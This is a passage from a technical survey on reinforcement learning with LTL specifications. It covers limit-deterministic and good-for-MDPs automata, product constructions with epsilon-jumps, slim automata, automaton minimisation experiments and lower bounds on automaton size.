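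Sickert and colleagues illustrate this with c or XG(a or F b). Its only G-subformula is G(a or F b), so there are two possible guesses. If the guess leaves the subformula out, the remaining formula simplifies to c, and the next letter decides whether the run accepts. If the guess includes it, the remaining formula becomes "true", and only G(a or F b) needs checking, which requires every position without a to have a b at that position or later. The accepting component tracks one such obligation at a time and stores the newer ones. Whenever the current obligation is met, the component takes an accepting transition and moves on to the stored ones. Infinitely many accepting transitions mean that every obligation is eventually met.

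For FG a or FG b there are four possible guesses. The empty guess reduces the formula to "false", and guessing both G a and G b demands more than necessary. Sickert and colleagues' implementation leaves out superfluous jumps like these. The result is an automaton with four states and two jumps:

- q0 is the initial state, loops on every label and has jumps to q1 and q2.
- q1 is accepting. The automaton stays there while a holds and otherwise moves to q3.
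- q2 is accepting. The automaton stays there while b holds and otherwise moves to q3.
- q3 is a rejecting sink, which the automaton never leaves.

The doubly exponential worst case is unavoidable because Sickert and colleagues give formulas of length proportional to n² for which every LDBA needs at least 2^(2^n) states. In their experiments, however, LDBAs were often much smaller than deterministic automata. For the formula (GF a1 or FG b1) and (GF a2 or FG b2), the LDBA had 5 states, the Rabin automaton from the tool Rabinizer had 13, and the Rabin automaton from the older tool ltl2dstar had 4,385. With three such pairs, the LDBA had 9 states and Rabinizer's automaton had 198, while ltl2dstar ran out of time or memory. For one formula with light nesting, however, the LDBA was larger, with 19 states compared with 7 for ltl2dstar's automaton.

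### The product with jumps

The product's states are still the pairs (s,q), and a pair is still accepting if q is. The action set becomes A together with one epsilon-action ε_r for each automaton state r that is the target of some jump. The action ε_r is available in (s,q) only if the automaton has a jump from q to r. Bozkurt and colleagues define the probability of moving from (s,q) to (s',q') under an action α as follows:

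- P(s,α,s'), if α is in A and q' = δ(q,L(s));
- 1, if α = ε_q', the automaton has a jump from q to q', and s' = s;
- 0, in all other cases.

The first case is the deterministic product from the previous section. In the second, the automaton changes state without reading a label, and the environment stays in s. The automaton reads L(s) from its new state when the policy next takes an environment action.

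If the automaton reads the label of the state the environment enters, the first case requires q' = δ(q,L(s')) and the second stays the same. Sickert et al. and Hasanbeig et al. define their products this way but start them in (s0,q0), so neither product reads the label of s0. This matters for the formula a and X(FG a or FG b), which requires a to hold in s0.

It is also easy to lose a label at the jump. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, define a run as a sequence of automaton states q0 q1 q2 ... with at most one jump, at some index j. Every other move, from q_i to q_(i+1), reads letter i. Taken literally, this means that no move reads letter j. A run for G a on the trace ∅ {a} {a} ... could then jump at the start, skip the ∅ and be accepting, although the trace violates the formula. The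 moves after the jump should read letters j, j+1 and so on. The product skips no label, because the environment doesn't move during a jump.

A path of the product contains at most one jump, because jumps lead only from the initial component to the accepting component, which the automaton never leaves. The jump has probability 1, so deleting it from a product path gives an environment path without changing the probability contributed by the environment. The limit on jumps also ensures that the environment keeps moving. Bozkurt and colleagues describe jumps as leading from the initial to the accepting component, but their formal conditions don't forbid jumps within the initial component. If two states there had jumps to each other, a policy could alternate between them forever while the environment stood still.

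Running the policy in the real environment requires one addition to the procedure for deterministic automata. When the policy prescribes an epsilon-action, the controller changes the stored automaton state without taking a step in the environment, then immediately looks up the action for the new pair of environment and automaton states.

### Early, late and wrong jumps

The running example and the automaton for FG a or FG b form sixteen pairs. If the automaton reads L(s), all of them are reachable except (s0,q3), because the environment is in s0 only at the start, before the automaton has read anything that could send it to q3. Let ε1 and ε2 be the jumps to q1 and q2. The initial pair (s0,q0) has four actions, "go", "try", ε1 and ε2, and each of (s1,q0), (s2,q0) and (s3,q0) has three, "stay", ε1 and ε2.

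The best policy takes "go" and jumps only after seeing where it led. In s1 it takes ε1, after which the automaton reads {a} forever and stays in q1. In s2 it takes ε2, and the automaton stays in q2. In s3 neither jump helps. The acceptance probability is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, which is also the satisfaction probability. Other ways of jumping do worse:

| Policy | Acceptance probability, reading L(s) | Acceptance probability, reading L(s') | Satisfaction probability |
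|---|---|---|---|
| go, then ε1 in s1 or ε2 in s2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| go, then ε1 wherever it led | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ε1 in s0, then go | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ε2 in s0, then go | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| go, and never jump | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| try, then ε1 in s1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| ε1 in s0, then try | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two conventions differ when the jump happens in s0. If the automaton reads L(s), it jumps to q1 before reading the empty label of s0, then reads that label when the environment leaves s0 and moves to the sink. If it reads L(s'), it has already processed the label of s0 before the first action, so the next label it reads is that of s1, s2 or s3. The run then avoids the sink if "go" leads to s1.

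Every policy in the table that uses "go" produces the same distribution over environment paths, so all of them satisfy the formula with probability 0.9. They differ only in how often the automaton's run is accepting. Suppose "go" leads to s1 and the policy takes ε2 there. The product path is

(s0,q0), (s1,q0), (s1,q2), (s1,q3), (s1,q3), ...

The trace is ∅ {a} {a} ..., which satisfies FG a, but the run ends in the sink because the jump was to the wrong state. Bozkurt and colleagues give a similar example and note that there is always a policy with the same environment paths that makes the right jump. The acceptance probability can therefore be lower than the satisfaction probability, but not higher, because only traces that satisfy the formula have accepting runs.

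Bad jumps can also make the wrong environment action look best. When the automaton reads L(s'), a policy that always jumps to q1 in s0 gets 0.6 with "go" and 0.8 with "try", so it would choose "try", although "go" is better for this formula.

A jump can have the right target and still come too early. On the trace {a} ∅ {a} {a} ..., jumping to q1 before the first letter fails at the second, while jumping at any point after the ∅ succeeds. Sickert and colleagues prove that waiting is always safe with their translation, because the automaton can stay in the initial component, jump later and still accept anything it could have accepted after an earlier jump. A policy can therefore wait until the environment has settled into its long-run behaviour, and the proof that these automata lose no probability rests on this idea. Abate and colleagues caution that waiting isn't safe in every LDBA.

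### What jumps cost a learner

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can find the right jumps by working backwards from the accepting pairs. A learner has to find them by trial and error, and it can't undo a jump. As Bozkurt and colleagues observe, an agent that guesses wrong has to wait for the next episode to guess differently.

In the running example, suppose an untrained learner picks uniformly among the available actions, the automaton reads L(s), and episodes are long enough for a jump to happen. Half of all episodes begin with a jump in s0, which immediately rules out acceptance. In the rest, the learner reaches s1 or s2 with probability 0.85, and half of its jumps there are wrong. The trace satisfies the formula in 85% of episodes, but the automaton's run is accepting in only 21.25%, so three out of four episodes that satisfy the formula receive no lasting reward. If the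 automaton reads L(s'), some early jumps succeed, and the run is accepting in 42.5% of episodes.

Hahn and colleagues built small environments that make the problem worse. In one, a counter starts at 12 and falls by one at each step to 0. Four labels hold while the counter is above 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a fifth holds once it is 0. The task is for one of the five labels to hold forever from some point on. (The paper prints the formula with "and", which no trace could satisfy, but its seven-state automaton fits "or".) The environment has only one action, so the agent has only the jump to learn. Four of the five jumps look right for most of the countdown and then fail. The results show that a smaller automaton is not always easier to learn with. With the same learning settings, the agent failed with the seven-state LDBA but learned the optimal policy with a 275-state automaton that never offers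 more than two successors.

Their second example shows the harm of jumping too early. An agent takes chocolates one at a time from five bowls of twelve, and from some point on the total number left must always be odd. Each chocolate taken switches the total between odd and even, so the agent has to empty a bowl and then keep choosing that bowl while the total is odd. A three-state LDBA allows the jump whenever the total is odd, which is almost always too early. The agent did not reliably learn an optimal policy with this automaton, but it did with a four-state one that allows the jump only after two odd totals in a row. Hahn and colleagues also built by hand an automaton for FG x or GF y that is not limit-deterministic and lets the agent revise a wrong choice any number of times.

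Jackermeier and Abate use a simpler safeguard, which forbids a jump if the current label would make it fail immediately. In the running example with L(s), this rules out every wrong jump: both jumps in s0 and s3, ε2 in s1 and ε1 in s2. The random learner's runs would then be accepting in every episode that satisfies the formula (85% of them). With the chocolates, the rule would help little, because an odd total now doesn't help predict the next one.

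Jumps can also add many actions. A formula with n G-subformulas has up to 2^n possible guesses in each initial state, although many are usually superfluous. Hahn and colleagues point out that LDBAs built from an ordinary nondeterministic Büchi automaton can have a number of jumps exponential in the size of that automaton. A learner that stores a value for each action needs one for every jump available in a pair. When environment actions are continuous, such as motor forces, there is no list of actions to add a jump to, so Jackermeier and Abate's policy learns a probability of jumping and otherwise samples an environment action. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) uses the same mixture.

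A jump takes up a step of the product but no time in the environment. If each product step discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9, a jump reduces all later rewards by 10%. For FG a or F b, Jackermeier and Abate give an LDBA where b leads directly to an accepting state, while FG a needs a jump. Suppose the automaton reads L(s') and the agent gets a reward of 1 in every accepting pair. A run that enters s2 at the first step collects 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 9. A run that enters s1 at the first step and then jumps collects 8.1, although it fulfils its part of the task just as quickly. Jumping in s0 would close the gap, but then the run fails if "go" leads to s2. Discounting every product step can thus push a learner towards early jumps, and reward schemes for LDBAs must account for this.

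The policy can also earn a reward for the jump itself before any label has confirmed the guess, because (s0,q1) is an accepting pair. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, add a counter of visits to accepting states to the product. Only environment actions can increase the counter, so a jump into an accepting state doesn't count as a visit.

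### Choosing the successor together with the action

Two other encodings avoid the separate step by merging the jump with an environment action. They need an automaton without label-free jumps, which can be built by combining each jump with the move that follows it. In the automaton for FG a or FG b, reading {a} in q0 can then lead to q0 or directly to q1.

Hahn and colleagues use the action set A × Q. The policy picks an environment action a and the automaton's next state q' as a pair (a,q'), which is valid if the automaton can move from its current state q to q' on the current label. In (s1,q0), for example, the policy can choose (stay,q0) to wait or (stay,q1) to jump. This works for any nondeterministic automaton, whether or not it is limit-deterministic.

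Weinhuber and colleagues identify the next automaton state by its position in an ordered list instead of by name. Their action set is A × {1, ..., k}, where k is the largest number of successors that any automaton state has on any label. They show that this is equivalent to A × Q but uses fewer actions. The running example has three environment actions, "go", "try" and "stay", and its automaton has four states and at most three successors per label. A × Q has 12 actions and the indexed set has 9. Adding two epsilon-actions to the environment's three gives 5. The same index can refer to different states: without the moves to the sink, successor 2 of q0 is q1 on {a} and q2 on {b}.

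Both encodings require the policy to know the label when it chooses the automaton's successor. Hahn and colleagues' labels L(s,a,s') can depend on the state that the environment enters, which the policy doesn't know yet. For example, the deterministic Rabin automaton for FG a or FG b remembers the last label. If it reads L(s'), its next state after "go" should be {a} with probability 0.6, {b} with probability 0.3 and ∅ with probability 0.1. But an action in A × Q has to specify one of these in advance. The action (go,{a}) leads to (s1,{a}) with probability 0.6, and by the definition all other transitions have probability 0. The probabilities sum to only 0.6, so the product is no longer an MDP. The best value would seem to be 0.8, from (try,{a}), instead of 0.9, even though the policy has no choice of successor in a deterministic automaton.

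Weinhuber and colleagues avoid this by using labels L(s,a), which the policy knows once it has chosen an action. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) uses the label of the current state, which the policy already knows. If labels depend on the next state, the policy could choose one automaton successor for each possible label, or choose after the environment has moved.

Epsilon-actions give a valid MDP whether the automaton reads L(s) or L(s'), since a jump reads no label and every other automaton move is deterministic. But the policy knows the next letter when it jumps only if the automaton reads L(s). With L(s'), the policy can make up for this by waiting to jump if the LDBA comes from Sickert and colleagues' translation, but not with every LDBA. For example, an LDBA for X(a or b) might have to jump just before the second letter, either to a state that requires a or to one that requires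 b. Under "go", a policy that sees the letter first satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, while one that has to guess does so with probability at most 0.6.

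## Which nondeterministic automata preserve the satisfaction probability

An automaton can accept exactly the right traces and still be unsuitable for a product, because the policy has to make the automaton's choices before it has seen the rest of the trace. Hahn and colleagues measure the loss by comparing two numbers for an environment M and an automaton A:

- PSem(M,A), the semantic probability, is the highest probability, over all policies for M, that A accepts the trace. This is the best satisfaction probability.
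- PSyn(M,A), the syntactic probability, is the highest probability, over all policies on the product, that the automaton's run is accepting. This is the best acceptance probability.

PSem depends only on which traces A accepts, so all automata for the same formula give the same value. PSyn also depends on the automaton's states and transitions. Planning or learning on the product can maximise only PSyn, the acceptance probability, so the result is reliable only if PSyn equals PSem.

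### Acceptance never exceeds satisfaction

For every environment M and automaton A, PSyn(M,A) ≤ PSem(M,A). To prove this, we turn any policy on the product into a policy for the environment alone. A controller runs the product policy, storing the automaton state and making the same random draws. This gives a probability distribution over environment actions for each environment history, which is all a policy has to provide. The environment's paths therefore have the same distribution as in the product.

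If the automaton's run in the product is accepting, then the trace has an accepting run, so A accepts the trace. Under every product policy, the probability that the run is accepting is therefore at most the probability that A accepts the trace, so PSyn cannot exceed PSem.

The definition of PSyn has to refer to the run. *On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) first defines it as the probability that the trace of the product path belongs to the automaton's language. Taken literally, this would make PSyn equal to PSem for every automaton that always has a move, because the product then has the same traces as the environment. The rest of the paper correctly requires the run to be accepting.

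### Automata that force a guess

Hahn and colleagues use coin flips to show how large the gap can be. At every step, a fair coin determines whether the label is {a} or {b}, regardless of the policy. After every letter, the automaton must guess the next one by moving either to a state that can read only {a} or to a state that can read only {b}. All its moves are accepting, but a wrong guess ends the run.

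Every sequence of {a} and {b} has an accepting run, the one in which all the guesses are correct, so PSem is 1. But no policy can predict a fair coin, so the first n guesses are all correct with probability 1/2^n. This tends to 0 as n grows, so PSyn is 0.

A smaller gap can still make the wrong action look best. This happens in the running example if the automaton for FG a or FG b from the previous section can't wait in its initial state. On the first letter, it has to move to q1, which then requires a forever, or to q2, which requires b forever. PSem is still 0.9, because the automaton accepts the same two traces as before. But the policy can no longer avoid the early guess described in that section. Its best option is "try" with q1, so PSyn is only 0.8, and "go" looks like the worse action. Schewe and colleagues have a similar example in which PSem is 1 and PSyn is 2/3.

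Guessing does not lower the satisfaction probability if the automaton can recover from a wrong guess. Suppose a wrong guess in the coin-flip automaton only led, through a non-accepting move, to another guess. With probability 1, infinitely many guesses would then be right, so PSyn would also be 1. No choice in this modified automaton changes which continuations of the trace it can still accept. Automata with this property are called semantically deterministic, and Schewe and colleagues cite a theorem that semantically deterministic Büchi automata preserve the satisfaction probability in every finite MDP.

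### Good-for-MDPs automata

Hahn and colleagues call an automaton A good for MDPs if PSyn(M,A) = PSem(M,A) for every finite MDP M. Deterministic automata satisfy this condition because each trace has only one run, so the policy can't choose a wrong run.

Good-for-games automata also preserve the satisfaction probability. They are defined using a game between Adam and Eve. In each round, Adam picks a letter and Eve moves the automaton along a transition for that letter. Eve wins if the resulting run is accepting or if the automaton doesn't accept Adam's infinite sequence of letters. An automaton is good for games if Eve has a strategy that always wins. Her strategy depends only on the letters so far, so a policy can follow it in any product and produce an accepting run on every trace that the automaton accepts.

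The LDBA for FG a fails this stricter test. Adam can play {a} until Eve jumps, then ∅ once, then {a} forever. This sequence satisfies FG a, but Eve's run ends at ∅. If she never jumps, Adam plays {a} forever, and her run never accepts. The requirement for MDPs is weaker because their transition probabilities don't depend on what the automaton does. This matters in practice, since good-for-games Büchi automata recognise only the languages that deterministic Büchi automata recognise, and the language of FG a is not one of them.

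We can test whether an automaton is good for MDPs by considering only finite Markov chains, where there are no environment actions to choose. Schewe and colleagues prove this by fixing a finite-memory policy that achieves PSem, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain with the same PSem. If PSyn equals PSem in this chain, the two are also equal in the original MDP. In the example above, fixing "go" gives a chain with PSem 0.9 and PSyn 0.6.

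Schewe and colleagues also give an exponential-time algorithm that decides whether a Büchi automaton is good for MDPs, and prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely. The hardness proof uses automata with two branches. The first branch allows any second letter, while the other requires a particular second letter but may accept more continuations. The policy has to choose a branch before it sees that letter. If the first branch accepts every continuation that the other does, the policy can always choose it without losing probability. Otherwise the automaton is not good for MDPs, because there is a chain where PSem is 3/4 and PSyn is 1/2. Deciding whether an automaton is good for MDPs is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the first branch accepts every continuation that the other does, which is PSPACE-hard.

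### Which limit-deterministic automata qualify

The automaton that must move to q1 or q2 on the first letter is limit-deterministic, so limit-determinism alone does not make an automaton good for MDPs. Weinhuber and colleagues repair a similar example by adding a loop on the initial state for every letter. The loop lets the policy delay the choice, but it also changes which traces the automaton accepts.

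An LDBA may fail to preserve the satisfaction probability even if it can wait indefinitely before jumping. Suppose its only jumps are guesses about a letter that the policy hasn't seen. A correct guess leads to permanent acceptance, and a wrong one to permanent rejection. The automaton accepts every sequence of coin flips, but the policy can guess only once, so PSyn is 1/2.

Hahn and colleagues call an LDBA suitable if it is good for MDPs, and note that the usual constructions produce suitable ones. In the form used here, where only the jump is nondeterministic, an LDBA is suitable if it can always delay the jump without losing accepted continuations. That is, if it could jump now and reach a state r after reading some further letters, it can also read those letters in the initial component and then jump to a state that accepts every continuation that r accepts. Sickert and colleagues' translation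 has this property. The one-bet automaton doesn't, because a bet made later concerns a different letter.

The proof that such an LDBA loses no probability has four steps:

1. Fix a finite-memory policy for the environment that achieves PSem. The environment, the policy's memory and the automaton's initial component together form a finite Markov chain.
2. With probability 1, the path eventually settles in a part of the chain that it never leaves and in which every possible finite stretch of states recurs infinitely often. Within each such part, the trace satisfies the formula either with probability 1 or with probability 0.
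3. Consider a part where the probability is 1. Almost every path has a successful jump at some finite time. There are only countably many combinations of a finite history and a jump, so at least one of them succeeds with positive probability. After that jump the automaton is deterministic, so some finite stretch of states leads to a point from which the run is accepting with probability 1.
4. Instead of jumping early, the policy waits in the initial component until this stretch has occurred, which happens with probability 1. It then makes the late jump that catches up, and the run is accepting with probability 1.

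The acceptance probability therefore equals PSem. In the running example, the path has settled as soon as it reaches s1, s2 or s3, so the best policy for FG a or FG b jumps in one of those states and not in s0.

### Carrying the property from one automaton to another

A game played on two automata, A and B, can extend the property to further classes. In each round, a spoiler picks a letter and extends a run of B with a transition for that letter, then a duplicator extends a run of A with a transition for the same letter. The duplicator wins if A's run is accepting or B's run is not. A simulates B if the duplicator can always win.

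Suppose A simulates B, both accept the same traces, and B is good for MDPs. Then A is also good for MDPs. A policy can track a run of B, make B's choices optimally, and use the duplicator's answers to move A. Whenever B's run is accepting, so is A's, so PSyn for A is at least as high as for B. PSyn for B equals PSem, which is the same for both automata and which PSyn cannot exceed, so PSyn for A equals PSem too. Any method for shrinking automata therefore preserves this property if its output simulates its input and accepts the same traces.

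Some automata are good for MDPs even though ordinary simulation can't establish it, as Hahn and colleagues show with GF a or GF b. Let B be a deterministic Büchi automaton for this formula. Automaton A has a central state where a run can wait and two side states, one that accepts if a recurs and one that accepts if b recurs. The spoiler reads a until the duplicator moves to a side state, and from then on reads only the letter that state doesn't accept on. If the duplicator never moves, A never accepts. A therefore fails to simulate B, but it is good for MDPs because a policy can wait until the path has settled and then move to a side state whose letter keeps recurring.

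Accepting-end-component simulation adds this information to the game. An accepting end component is a part of the product where the policy can stay forever while taking accepting transitions infinitely often. At some point, the spoiler must announce that B's run has entered such a component and commit to what will recur there. The duplicator now also wins if the spoiler never makes this announcement or breaks the commitment. This requirement is fair because under a memoryless policy the product is a finite Markov chain, where almost every path eventually repeats the same set of transitions forever.

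The outcome of the game depends on how much the spoiler must reveal. If the claim names only one accepting transition, the spoiler can name one whose letter contains neither a nor b, which doesn't help the duplicator choose a side. Letting the duplicator replace the named transition with another accepting transition that the spoiler takes later is enough to show that A is good for MDPs, because the duplicator can then wait for one whose letter contains a or b.

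### Slim automata

Hahn and colleagues used simulation to justify a new construction, slim automata, which have at most two successors for each state and letter. The construction starts from any Büchi automaton with accepting transitions. It tracks the set S of states that the original automaton could be in, and the subset S' of S that it could have reached through an accepting transition since the last reset.

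For each letter, the slim automaton has at most two moves:

- **Continue.** Update both sets. If S' has become equal to S, reset S' to the empty set and count the move as accepting.
- **Promote.** Update both sets, discard S, put S' in its place and reset S' to the empty set. This move is always accepting, and is available only if the updated S' is not empty.

Each original state is in neither set, in S only or in both, so n states give at most 3^n slim states.

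The two-state automaton for FG a waits in p0, may move to p1 when it reads a, and can stay in p1 only while a holds. Suppose only the loop on p1 is accepting. The slim automaton built from this automaton has four states and starts with S = {p0}. After one {a}, S is {p0,p1} and S' is empty. At a second {a} in a row, the loop on p1 puts p1 into S', which allows a promotion that leaves S = {p1}. After promotion, every {a} gives an accepting move, and the first letter without a ends the run. In the running example, promotion is possible only after the path has reached s1, where it is always right, whereas the original automaton can move to p1 as soon as a holds once.

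For FG a, promotion happens only once and the slim automaton is limit-deterministic. In general, a run can promote repeatedly, so slim automata usually aren't limit-deterministic. They are good for MDPs because they simulate a standard LDBA. This LDBA also tracks the reachable states, but its jump can select any non-empty subset of them. The duplicator keeps the spoiler's set inside its S, and promotes whenever promotion would preserve this containment. The slim automaton then takes at least one accepting transition between any two accepting transitions of the LDBA.

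Hahn and colleagues describe three properties of an automaton that help a learner that starts with random choices. They help a planner little, since it can calculate which successor is best. The first is a low branching degree, which means fewer options to try. If success takes five correct choices in a row, random choices succeed with probability 1/32 when there are two options each time, but only 1/3,125 when there are five. The second is cautiousness, which means that the automaton offers a choice only when there is some evidence for it, such as two letters {a} in a row. The third is forgiveness, which means that the learner can correct a wrong choice later.

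### What the experiments with these automata found

The countdown and the chocolates in the previous section tested low branching and cautiousness. To test forgiveness, Hahn and colleagues built an environment with misleading clues for the formula FG x or GF y. After the best first action, the path is labelled either x or y for about fifty steps on average. Afterwards, only GF y can be satisfied if the label was x, and only FG x if it was y. A learner that chooses based on the early labels therefore chooses wrongly. An ordinary LDBA did worst and a hand-built forgiving automaton did best. The slim automaton was in between, because a run can recover from wrongly choosing GF y but not from wrongly choosing FG x.

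They also trained a neural policy to balance a pole on a moving cart while satisfying the same formula. On the left two thirds of the track, x and y alternate at every step, so staying there satisfies GF y. On the right third, y always holds, but the cart must first cross a barrier, and it fails to do so with probability 1/3. They compared a four-state LDBA, an eight-state slim automaton and a four-state forgiving automaton, with identical training settings. They conclude from the learning curves that the choice of automaton matters, although each curve averages only three runs.

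Another experiment asked how often an ordinary translator already produces automata that are good for MDPs. Hahn and colleagues generated 1,000 random LTL formulas with four propositions and translated them with Spot, a general-purpose tool. They then checked whether each automaton simulates an LDBA derived from it:

| Outcome | Formulas |
|---|---|
| Deterministic, so no check needed | 315 |
| Passed ordinary simulation | 103 |
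| Passed only accepting-end-component simulation | 12 |
| Simulation failed | 501 |
| No result after 10 minutes | 69 |

The check therefore succeeded for 115 of the 685 nondeterministic automata, about 17%. More of them could be good for MDPs, because an automaton can have this property without passing these tests. The 115 automata from Spot had 15.21 states on average, compared with 46.35 for those from Owl, a tool that builds LDBAs directly. But the ratio of Spot's automaton size to Owl's averaged 1.03, and Spot's automaton was smaller for only about 24% of the formulas. A few very large automata from Owl probably explain most of the difference between the average sizes.

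### Shrinking automata by leaving choices to chance

Finding the smallest good-for-MDPs automaton is hard. Schewe and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-hard even to decide whether two states are enough. Weinhuber and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing the smaller automaton to read a larger alphabet and make some of its moves at random. Their reduction has four steps:

1. **Turn choices into letters.** If the automaton has up to k successors per letter, replace each letter σ by k letters (σ,1), ..., (σ,k), where the number says which successor to take. The automaton becomes deterministic. The policy picks the number together with the environment action, so the product stays the same.
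2. **Reverse the acceptance condition.** Treat the result as a co-Büchi automaton, in which a run is accepting if it takes the marked transitions only finitely often. It now accepts exactly the sequences that it rejected before.
3. **Minimise.** Apply a polynomial-time algorithm by Abu Radi and Kupferman that finds a smallest good-for-games co-Büchi automaton. The result may be nondeterministic again.
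4. **Reverse back and randomise.** Return to Büchi acceptance, and pick each successor at random with equal probability.

The third step depends on marking transitions, rather than states, as accepting. *On the Succinctness of Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe and Tang, 2023) reports that the same minimisation is intractable when acceptance is on states.

For random choices to be safe, a randomly chosen run has to be accepting with probability 1 on every sequence that the automaton from the first step accepts, and with probability 0 on every other sequence. The first condition holds because the minimised co-Büchi automaton rejects every sequence that the automaton from the first step accepts. Every run on such a sequence therefore takes marked transitions infinitely often, which makes it accepting under Büchi acceptance.

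In the second half, the co-Büchi automaton accepts the sequence, so some run eventually avoids marked transitions forever. The minimised automaton is semantically deterministic, so a random choice never rules out such a run. It is also deterministic within its strongly connected parts without marked transitions, so no later random choice can affect a run that stays there. A random run has repeated chances to enter such a part at the right point, and with probability 1 it eventually does. It then takes only finitely many marked transitions, so Büchi acceptance fails, as it should. Li and colleagues made this argument for Markov chains, and Weinhuber and colleagues extend it to MDPs.

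In the new product, the probability of moving from (s,q) to (s',q') is P(s,a,s') multiplied by the probability that the automaton moves from q to q'. The policy still picks the environment action and the number from the first step, but the nondeterminism introduced by minimisation is resolved at random. A controller that runs the policy in the environment therefore has to sample the automaton's moves itself.

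Weinhuber and colleagues applied the reduction to automata from Owl and to slim automata. These are the state counts for the largest version of each formula in their main comparison:

| Task | Owl | Owl, reduced | Slim | Slim, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRP[8]: after every message, an acknowledgement is eventually sent and arrives within 8 steps | 261 | 21 | 1,277 | 146 |
| LIB[6]: at least one of 6 signals keeps changing | 25 | 14 | 129 | 66 |
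| NU[6]: a chain of 6 nested "until" conditions follows every trigger | 433 | 249 | 1,425 | 753 |
| TDR[8]: infinitely often, a is followed by b exactly 8 steps later | 256 | 256 | 257 | 130 |
| LFR[8]: 8 nested "eventually" conditions hold and a sequence of 8 events recurs | 137 | 138 | 138 | 59 |

The reduction works best on BRP. As the limit rises from 6 to 8 steps, Owl's automaton grows from 69 to 261 states, but the reduced one grows only from 17 to 21. The reduction doesn't shrink Owl's automata on TDR, and on LFR it adds one state because it makes the rejecting sink explicit. Reducing Owl's BRP[8] automaton took 0.14 seconds, while reducing the slim automaton for NU[6] took 163 seconds.

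Weinhuber and colleagues expect smaller automata to help reinforcement learning as well, but their experiments measure only size and running time. The countdown shows that a smaller automaton can be harder to learn with.

### A direct construction for recurring events

TDR[n] is the formula GF(a and X^n b), where X^n stands for n nested "next" operators. A deterministic automaton has to record at which of the last n steps a held, because b could hold n steps after any of them. This takes about 2^n states. A nondeterministic automaton only has to select one occurrence of a, count n steps and check for b. If b doesn't hold at that step, the automaton can repeat this with a later a.

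Weinhuber and colleagues generalise this to formulas GF φ where a finite prefix is enough to confirm φ. They begin with a nondeterministic automaton on finite traces that accepts once φ is confirmed. They then let every state return to the initial state on any letter, and mark this return as accepting if the same letter could have completed φ. For n = 10, the results were:

| Method | States | Total time |
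|---|---|---|
| Owl, then reduction | 1,024 | 23.67 s |
| Slim, then reduction | 514 | 0.91 s |
| Direct construction | 11 | 0.09 s |

For formulas of this form, the direct construction produces an automaton with at most 2^O(m) states, where m is the length of φ. The general constructions usually produce a deterministic automaton for these formulas, and its number of states can be doubly exponential in m.

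Weinhuber and colleagues also state that random choices make the run accepting with probability 1 on every trace that satisfies GF φ. This is too strong, as shown by GF(a and F b) on a trace where each gap between an a and the next b is one step longer than the last. After selecting an a, the automaton must not return to its initial state before b arrives. If it returns with probability 1/2 at each step, its chance of lasting through a gap halves with each new gap. The sum of these chances is finite, so with probability 1 the automaton succeeds only finitely often, although the trace satisfies the formula.

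The automaton is still good for MDPs, by the theorem that Schewe and colleagues cite, because all its states accept the same traces and it is therefore semantically deterministic. In a finite Markov chain, the probability that gaps keep growing like this is 0. Once the path has settled in a bottom strongly connected component, some finite sequence that completes φ recurs, and each attempt to follow it succeeds with at least some fixed positive probability.

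### How small good-for-MDPs automata can be

Schewe and Tang use a closely related task to compare the sizes of different types of automata. Words are made of 0, 1 and a marker $, and a word is accepted if it infinitely often contains a 1 that is the nth letter before a marker, with only 0s and 1s between the two. A good-for-MDPs automaton with n + 2 states is enough, because the policy can pick a 1, count the letters after it, and try again any number of times. Schewe and Tang prove that every deterministic Büchi automaton for this task needs at least 2^n/(n + 2) states, and a revised version of Schewe and colleagues' paper raises the bound to 2^(n−1). Good-for-games Büchi automata are at most quadratically smaller than deterministic ones, so they need at least on the order of 2^(n/2) states.

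The advantage disappears if the condition applies only to the first marker, because the policy then gets only one attempt. An unrestricted nondeterministic automaton still needs only n + 2 states, because an accepting run can select the right 1 based on later input. But a policy can't base its choice on when the first marker will come, and Schewe and Tang prove that a good-for-MDPs automaton for this task needs at least 2^n states. They prove the same bound for a related task that a nondeterministic automaton can recognise with n + 1 states. For n = 1, they combine this smaller automaton with a Markov chain and find that PSem is 1/4 but PSyn is only 1/8.

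Making an arbitrary Büchi automaton good for MDPs can therefore require exponentially many states, and the slim construction's 3^n is not far from the lower bound of 2^n. For LTL formulas, Hahn and colleagues derive the doubly exponential worst case from the difficulty of the planning problem. Given a good-for-MDPs automaton, computing the best satisfaction probability takes time polynomial in the size of the product, so a substantially faster translation would make it possible to solve the planning problem faster than the lower bound proved by Courcoubetis and Yannakakis allows.

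## How a policy induces a distribution over paths, and what share satisfies the formula

PSem and PSyn are maxima over all policies. Each policy induces a distribution over infinite paths, built from the probabilities of finite histories. The policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a path drawn from this distribution satisfies the formula.

The probability of a finite history is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities along it. In the running example, if a policy picks "go" and "try" with probability 0.5 each, the history "s0, go, s1" has probability 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.3 and "s0, try, s1" has probability 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4.

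The probability of an infinite path is a product of infinitely many factors, and this product is often 0. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, every particular sequence of heads and tails has probability 0, although one of them will occur. Adding up the probabilities of single paths therefore doesn't work in general, so the theory assigns probabilities to sets of paths. The cylinder set of a finite history contains all infinite paths that begin with that history, and its probability is that of the history. These values are consistent because the probabilities of all one-step extensions of a history add up to the history's probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) recalls that exactly one probability measure on infinite paths agrees with all these values. The measure assigns a probability to every set that can be formed from cylinder sets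 by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions.

### Why the satisfying paths have a probability

Not every set of paths is covered, as *Bounded Satisfiability for PCTL* (2012) points out. But the set of paths that satisfy an LTL formula always is. Whether a holds at step k depends only on the first k steps, so the paths with a at step k form a finite union of cylinder sets. From there:

- F a is the union of these sets over all k.
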